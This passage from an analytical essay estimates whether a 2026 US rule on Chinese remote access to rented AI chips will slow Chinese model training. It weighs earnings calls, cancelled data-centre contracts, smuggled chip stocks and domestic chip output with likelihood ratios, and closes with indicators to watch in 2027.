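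Wu then said that the chips made by Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head could already support training even very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and investors will pay more for it if they believe him. He would probably have praised the chips whatever effect the rule had.

His remarks about quantity are more useful. He expected T-Head's production to rise substantially in 2027 or 2028, and said that "once we get there" Alibaba would be better able to control how fast it improved its models. So Alibaba hasn't reached that level of production yet. A chip that can train a very large model doesn't help much with the next one if Alibaba can't make enough of those chips in time.

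An analyst might give Lau's admission a likelihood ratio of 2.5 (50% likely if the rule slows training, 20% if it doesn't) and Wu's remarks 1.2 (60% and 50%), which multiply to 3. The calls leave out some important companies, including ByteDance and DeepSeek, which aren't listed on a stock exchange and so didn't have to tell investors anything.

### Cancelled contracts

Chinese companies had shown that they valued rented chips before the rule existed. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters reported on 12 November that some of them were contacting data centre operators abroad to reserve capacity. Reuters's three unnamed sources said the companies feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help a bill to restrict remote access. A company wouldn't hurry to reserve chips it could easily replace at home, although reserving capacity costs little if the customer can cancel.

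After the rule, suppliers reportedly restricted supply. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were refusing to supply chips to cloud companies that would rent *any* of the capacity to Chinese firms, although the rule allows renting below the threshold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

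SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is the closest measure of the rule's direct effect, but it is hard to convert into chips. In late November a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States, or about $63,000 a year. At that price $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 chips for one year, or 40,000 for five. The total also doesn't show how much of the business was Chinese or how much was only delayed. A deal waiting for a licence could still go ahead in February.

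Some of those deals might have fallen through without the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia was already telling data centre customers to reduce their Chinese business. But Nvidia's limit, half of a customer's rented chips, was looser than what sellers demanded later, and Nvidia may have imposed it because it expected a rule. Attributing all the cancellations to the rule would therefore overestimate its effect only slightly.

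The data centre operators lose money from these cancellations even if their Chinese customers find chips elsewhere, as some will. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry to investors. It benefits from reporting dramatic figures but loses customers if those figures prove wrong. Its contracts figure probably deserves more trust than a ministry's statement, but less than a regulator's licence records would.

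### Putting the reactions together

If the analyst multiplies the ratios for the protest, the earnings calls and the shares, she gets 1.1 × 3 × 2 = 6.6. If she started at even odds, her probability that the rule slows training rises from 50% to 87%.

That is too high, because the shares and the calls aren't independent. Investors read the same rule as Lau and Wu did, and many follow the same analysts. On Wednesday and Thursday they were reacting to the calls. Even Tuesday's fall mostly shows that investors expected what Lau then confirmed. Once the analyst has counted the calls, a ratio of 1.2 might be right for the shares.

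| Evidence | Ratio | Estimate if counted separately | Ratio after allowing for overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 50% | | 50% |
| Protest and threat | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Earnings calls | 3 | 77% | 3 | 77% |
| Fall in shares | 2 | 87% | 1.2 | 80% |

The cancelled contracts also overlap with the calls as evidence. Lau may well have heard from Tencent's overseas suppliers before his call, in which case his forecast of a delay would already reflect what they told him. Adding the contracts at 1.2 would bring the estimate to 83%.

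The earnings calls matter far more than anything else in the table. If the analyst suspects that Lau was making excuses and lowers the calls' ratio from 3 to 2, the estimate after the shares is 73% instead of 80%. The starting point matters about as much. Someone who began at 30%, because earlier controls leaked, would end at 63%. Varying the protest's ratio between 1 and 1.2 changes the final estimate by only about 3 points.

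### The same evidence and 2030

The same evidence has little bearing on whether China will be behind the United States in AI in 2030. That is a different claim, even if a politician cites the evidence to support it.

Suppose the analyst thinks China has a 62% chance of being behind in 2030 if the rule slows training in the next year, and a 58% chance if it doesn't. If she gives the slowdown a 50% chance, her estimate for 2030 is 60%. If the evidence raises the chance of a slowdown by 30 points, to 80%, her estimate for 2030 rises by only about 1 point, to about 61% (0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 58%).

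The 4-point difference between 62% and 58% is small because, over four years, laboratories can make up for a delay of a few months, new chip factories can open, and Washington can change its rules again. If the analyst thought an early delay mattered much more, and used 70% and 50%, her estimate for 2030 would rise from 60% to 66%. The difference could also be negative. Lau and Wu both predicted that Chinese chips would improve quickly, and if the rule speeds that up, a slow 2027 might make China more competitive in 2030.

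This calculation assumes that the reactions are evidence about 2030 only through what they show about next year's training. Wu's comments on T-Head's production are direct evidence about 2030, but they may be biased because he has shares to sell.

### Computing power already in China

For an independent check, the most important question is how much computing power Chinese laboratories could still use if they lost the rented chips.

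Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the controls. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment by value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's.

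The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely. To distinguish these from AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divided the value of shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of machines. They got $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits an AI server but is far too high for an ordinary one. The shipments could still have included some ordinary servers, and we can't tell from the gap which chips the machines contained. But the figures come partly from Chinese customs officers, who had no reason to help an American newsletter prove that smuggling was widespread.

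These chips are evidence both for and against the claim. If the licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours closes that route, Chinese companies lose more than their rented chips. But the rule doesn't affect chips already in China, which could keep training going through 2027.

A laboratory can also protect its training by moving other work to Chinese chips. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power, 60 in China and 40 rented abroad, and uses half for training and half for running its models for users. If the rule takes away 30 rented units and users still need 50, training falls from 50 units to 20. But if the laboratory can buy enough Chinese chips to take over 30 units of the users' work, it can keep all 50 units for training.

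Mitchell's remark about needing few Chinese chips for inference suggests that Tencent could do something like this. Lau still expected a delay, so either the rearranging must be slow or the chips in China must be too scattered to train one large model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis expects laboratories to train more in China and run their models abroad, where they could use smaller data centres.

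### Chinese chips and the gap between models

Chinese companies are buying plenty of chips from domestic makers. According to IDC, 678,000 Nvidia chips made up 34% of the market in the first half of 2026, which implies that buyers received about 1.3 million chips from other makers, presumably most of them Chinese. But chip counts are weak evidence about training, because a chip can be good enough to answer users' questions and still be slow or unreliable when thousands of them have to work together.

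Evidence on training is thinner and older. SemiAnalysis reported before the rule that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. McGuire wants the controls to stay, so someone who wants them lifted might read the same production figures differently. Chinese companies' orders fit McGuire's argument better than they fit Wu's praise for T-Head. According to the think tank IFP, these companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect rationing, but these companies wouldn't have ordered so many if domestic chips worked as well.

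The gap between Chinese and American models would be a poor guide to this rule's effects in the short run. Analysts usually measure the gap as the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. Existing rentals can continue until 17 February, and a laboratory needs months to train and test a large model, so the first model that the rule could have delayed probably won't appear before the middle of 2027.

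The gap can also change for other reasons. If American laboratories speed up, it will widen even if Chinese training doesn't change. It can narrow if Chinese laboratories learn to copy American models more cheaply by training on their answers. The claim compares Chinese training with what it would otherwise have been, and no published score measures that.

The independent evidence leaves the claim likely, but a little less so than the reactions suggested. Chinese chips still seem poor for training, but China already has a lot of Nvidia chips. If the analyst puts the chance of a stock that large at 35% when the rule slows training and 50% when it doesn't, the ratio of 0.7 lowers her estimate from 83% to 77%.

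### What to watch in 2027

The table lists things that should change the estimate, and how each of them could mislead.

| When | What might happen | Estimate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 17 February | BIS refuses most licences and data centres drop their Chinese customers | Up | Customers may move to small data centres or to the United States |
| After 19 January | BIS raises the threshold or adds exemptions | Down | It may have given way to American cloud companies, not to Beijing |
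| First half of the year | Rents for B300s in China fall back towards American rents | Down | Demand may have fallen, or Beijing may have let in more H200s |
| Any month | China's recorded imports of Taiwanese servers collapse | Up | Smugglers may relabel the goods, or China may stop publishing |
| From mid-year | Tencent releases its next Hunyuan model without an unusual delay | Down | Tencent may have trained a smaller model than it planned |
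| Each quarter | Alibaba's cloud revenue keeps growing by 50% or more | Slightly down | Cloud growth measures inference more than training |

The Hunyuan release is the most direct check, because Lau said it would be late. He gave no date, so the analyst should work out the usual interval between versions before the release, when she can't yet choose one to fit the result. If the model is on time but much smaller than its rivals, the rule may have reduced its quality instead of delaying it, and the claim as worded would not cover that effect.

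Retaliation early in the year would be hard to interpret. The truce expires on 10 January, so Beijing could bring back its rare-earth controls because the wider talks had failed. Retaliation would be better evidence of the remote-access rule's effect if Beijing named the rule and offered to stop once Washington dropped it, particularly if data centres had already started to cut off Chinese customers.

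An even better sign would be a change in what Beijing lets its own companies buy. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Washington has been willing to consider H200 sales to China case by case, and Beijing was the more reluctant side for most of the year. If Beijing now approved several hundred thousand H200s for use on the mainland, it would give up some of the protection it has built for Huawei and T-Head. It would be much more likely to do that if the loss of rented chips was holding up training, so a ratio of 3 would be reasonable. But the new chips would also shorten the delay, so the analyst would have to count the approval as evidence that the rule had hurt, and then lower her forecast of how much it would hurt from then on.
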